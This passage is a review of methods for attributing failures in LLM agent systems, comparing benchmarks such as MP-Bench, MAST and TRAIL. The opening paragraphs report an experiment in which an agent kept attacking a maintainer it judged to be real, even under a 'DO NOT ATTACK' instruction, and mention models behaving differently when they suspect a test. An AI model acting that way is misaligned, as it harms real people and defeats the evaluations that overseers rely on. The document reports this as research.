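The added facts changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun, so a lack of evidence that the maintainer was real cannot explain the attack. An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

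This design avoids several weaknesses of the other methods. The researchers restarted from the same point each time, changed only the information under test, and repeated the reruns. They did not need to guess what a correct action would have been. But the edited summary sometimes contradicted itself, because it kept the agent's earlier conclusions beside the new facts. The model may have given those conclusions more weight while working than when answering a question.

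The simulated replies may also be a problem, since a model that notices them may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test.

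## MP-Bench: experts who blame different steps

A rerun can show that a correction would have saved a failed run. But if either of two corrections would have saved it, a rerun can't show which mistake was the cause, and people may disagree. Who&When and TraceElephant settle such cases with a rule and one agreed label per run. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a single label hides real disagreement. Their benchmark, MP-Bench (for "multi-perspective"), keeps every expert's answer.

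In the MP-Bench example, two analysts read the same failed log. One expects the agents to search the web before writing any code, while the other thinks it acceptable to start with code, so they blame different steps. Rereading the log can't settle this, because they disagree about how the system should have worked. A behaviour specification that required a search first would have settled it.

### Three experts and 289 logs

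MP-Bench uses the same two systems and sources of questions as Who&When. It has 169 long logs from Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 short ones from CaptainAgent, averaging eight. Three experts with 5 to more than 10 years' experience in AI worked through every log independently. They marked each step they considered a failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total.

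Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%.

Some of this disagreement may come from how strict each expert was. Under the written instructions, experts had to judge whether each action was correct, not whether it caused the failure. In the hotel log, the searcher opened the wrong hotel's page and corrected the mistake one step later. A strict expert would mark the mistaken step and a lenient one would not, even if both blamed the calculator for the wrong total.

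In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared an automatic grader with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. The grader disagreed with people 65 times, and in 48 of those cases it had read the criterion more strictly than they had. Only three disagreements concerned what the evidence showed.

Differences in strictness probably don't explain all of the disagreement. If the experts had differed only in strictness, and always in the same order, the strictest and the most lenient would have disagreed on 84% of the marked steps (the 28% with two marks plus the 56% with one). The highest disagreement that In and colleagues report between any two experts is about 60%.

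A narrower question also seems to produce more agreement. TraceElephant's annotators, who each chose one step under a stated rule, reached an alpha of 0.64 before any discussion. In and colleagues report no alpha, but their percentages imply a value of at most about 0.48. The comparison is rough because choosing one step is a different task from marking every step that seems wrong.

### Scoring a ranked list

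In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, and a developer would start at the top. A language model produces a comparable ranking by reading the log three times and listing every error it finds each time. The steps it lists most often come first.

The score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), comes from research on search engines. It gives the most credit for putting the most important items first:

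DCG = Σ (2^gᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the experts' ranking

Here gᵢ is the number of experts who marked the step in position i. A step with three marks is worth 7 points, one with two marks 3 points, and one with a single mark 1 point. The formula then divides these points by a number that grows with the position. The paper illustrates its rankings with a four-step log:

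| Position | Divide by | Experts' ranking | Points | Model's ranking | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Step 1 | 7 | Step 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | Step 3 | 3 | Step 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | Step 2 | 1 | Step 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.32 | Step 4 | 1 | Step 4 | 1 |

The experts' ranking adds up to 9.82 and the model's to 7.35, so the model's nDCG is 7.35 / 9.82, or 0.75. Putting these four steps in random order would score 0.78 on average. The random score is this high because every step has at least one mark. In a real log, many steps have no marks and add nothing to the total, which lowers the random score, especially in long logs. An nDCG therefore means little without the random score for the same logs.

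### Results against chance

The main results count only the first five positions:

| Model | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Chance | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Every model beat chance, most by a wide margin, but the table has no human score for comparison. In and colleagues could have provided one by ranking a single expert's marks against those of the other two, which would have shown how far a capable person falls short of 1.

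Combining one reading from each of three models worked better than combining three readings from one model. The best combinations scored 0.50 on the long logs and 0.82 on the short ones. In and colleagues credit the variety of model families and recommend mixing them, but their results support this advice only weakly. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120B, together scored 0.48 on the long logs and 0.80 on the short ones. Replacing one of them with Claude raised the long-log score by only 0.01 to 0.02 and changed the short-log score by between −0.01 and +0.02. Differences this small may be due to chance, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's own short-log score differed by 0.02 between two of the paper's tables that used the same settings. Most of the gain seems to come from using different models, even when one company made them all.

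The paper's advice about temperature is also too general. The claim that models consistently do worse at temperature zero, because their answers vary less, clearly held only for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.39 at zero and 0.46 at one. GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.587 at zero and 0.592 at one, and did slightly worse at 0.7 than at zero. Using more readings is a safer recommendation, since going from three to ten raised the long-log scores of all six models by 0.03 to 0.06.

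### Were the earlier benchmarks at fault?

In and colleagues conclude that language models looked poor at failure attribution because the benchmarks wrongly assumed one correct answer, not because the models lacked ability. Their experiments don't establish this because they changed the task, the scoring and the models together.

The models in MP-Bench had to list every error, as the experts did, and a list earns partial credit. A model that puts the most widely blamed step third still scores well, whereas it would score zero under Who&When's single-step attribution. The models were also mostly newer than GPT-4o, the main model in the original Who&When tests. The MP-Bench prompt also numbers the steps, and that change alone more than doubled GPT-4o's step accuracy on Who&When. Who&When's lower scores were therefore partly due to its unnumbered steps, a problem unrelated to experts' perspectives.

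Repeated sampling doesn't solve the older task either. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that when a large Qwen model named the critical step 40 times for each failed run, the majority answer matched the label only 29.6% of the time. TraceElephant's result was similar, at about 30%, with full traces and a stricter rule for assigning blame.

Naagarajan and Streif provide better support for In and colleagues. They asked a Mistral model to find the decisive step in failed τ-bench airline runs. In most of these runs the agent gave up, and by convention the step where it did so was labelled decisive. The model matched the label in 41% of one agent's runs and 5% of another's. When they explained the convention to the model, the figures rose to 85% and 31%. Much of its apparent failure therefore came from using a different definition of "decisive".

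They also checked how often a failed run has a step after which the agent can no longer succeed. They replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs by one small Llama model and found such a step in only 66 (11%). In GPT-4.1's failures on the telephone tasks of τ²-bench, the share was 87%. Whether it makes sense to look for such a step therefore depends on the agent and the task.

A direct test of In and colleagues' conclusion would score the same model answers twice, once against a single agreed step and once against the experts' ranking.

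### MAST: naming the kind of failure

Developers can avoid the argument over steps by asking what kind of failure occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a classification for this purpose, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from a close reading of 150 traces. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- System design: for example, agents repeat finished steps or lose the conversation history.
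- Misalignment between agents: an agent restarts the conversation for no reason, or ignores what another agent has told it.
- Task verification: the system stops too early, or nobody properly checks the result.

The annotators refined the definitions together over several rounds and reached a kappa of 0.88, which appears to be far better agreement than in MP-Bench. Their task was easier because two people can agree that a run lacked a proper check without agreeing on where the check belonged. The refined definitions probably helped too, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on how the agents should have worked.

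Cemri and colleagues used a model judge to help extend the labels to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. System design problems were the largest category. In two case studies, they tried to repair the failures they had found and concluded that many would need more than simple changes.

MAST labels are most useful across many failed runs. If 40 of 100 failed runs lack a proper check of the result, a developer knows to add one without having to decide which step to blame in each run. A label helps much less with a single failure because it doesn't locate the fault.

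The categories also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's 14 kinds of failure (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise in these systems, because each agent holds its own history. Other failures require separate owners or private information, so they occur only in these systems.

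### TRAIL: listing every error

The opposite approach is to record every error without deciding which one caused the failure. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) does this for 148 traces, 31 from a programming agent and the rest from a research system that answers GAIA questions. The traces contain 1,987 spans, each a recorded operation such as a model or tool call. Four annotators found 841 errors and gave each a location, a category and an impact rating of low, medium or high. The 21 categories cover reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution, which includes faults outside the model such as a missing password or an overloaded service.

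Badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors. That share may not be typical, because the researchers gave the programming agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, but they measured how often reviewers changed existing annotations, which is a weaker test than comparing independent ones. Reviewers checked 63 finished traces and changed the annotations on 62 spans, which was 5.6% of the spans in one group and 5.3% in the other. People who start from someone else's marks tend to keep them, so this rate is poor evidence of what two annotators would have marked independently. The percentages are also low because most spans contain no error. If the reviewed traces were typical, about 360 of their spans contained errors, and 62 changes are equal to about a sixth of that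 number.

The main score, joint accuracy, requires both the right span and the right category. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 18% on the research traces and 5% on the programming ones. The programming traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same traces with two methods. In TRAIL's own method, the model reads the whole trace at once. Sanayei and colleagues' grader, Sauron, groups categories of error that are likely to share evidence, searches the trace for each group, and checks each claim against the original record before accepting it.

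| Method with GPT-5.6 Sol | Research: right span | Research: span and category | Programming: right span | Programming: span and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL's own method | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

With the same model, Sauron doubled the joint score on both sets of traces, at about twice the cost. It often found the right span but gave the wrong category, particularly in the programming traces. Some of these mismatches may occur because an error can fit more than one category. In the hotel log, the calculator's missing breakfasts could count as a misunderstood task or as a misread result.

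These scores are hard to compare with the 2025 ones because researchers describe the measure differently. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a method's reported errors that match the annotations. Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of annotated errors that the method finds. An average trace has between five and six errors, so a method that reports only one error and gets it right scores 100% by the first definition and about 18% by the second.

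A developer with a full list of errors also has to decide which to fix first. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one faulty span in 81% of TRAIL's traces, with an average of four. The impact ratings give some guidance, but they are one annotator's opinion, and nobody checked them by correcting the errors and rerunning the agents.

Later work has tried to make the lists more dependable by choosing the traces more carefully. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) started with 2,790 traces and found errors in 1,890. It kept 1,000 in which the trace alone is enough to prove the error and the faulty passage has clear boundaries. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many ambiguous cases like those that divided MP-Bench's experts. A method that does well on the remaining traces may therefore do worse on the failures developers meet in practice.
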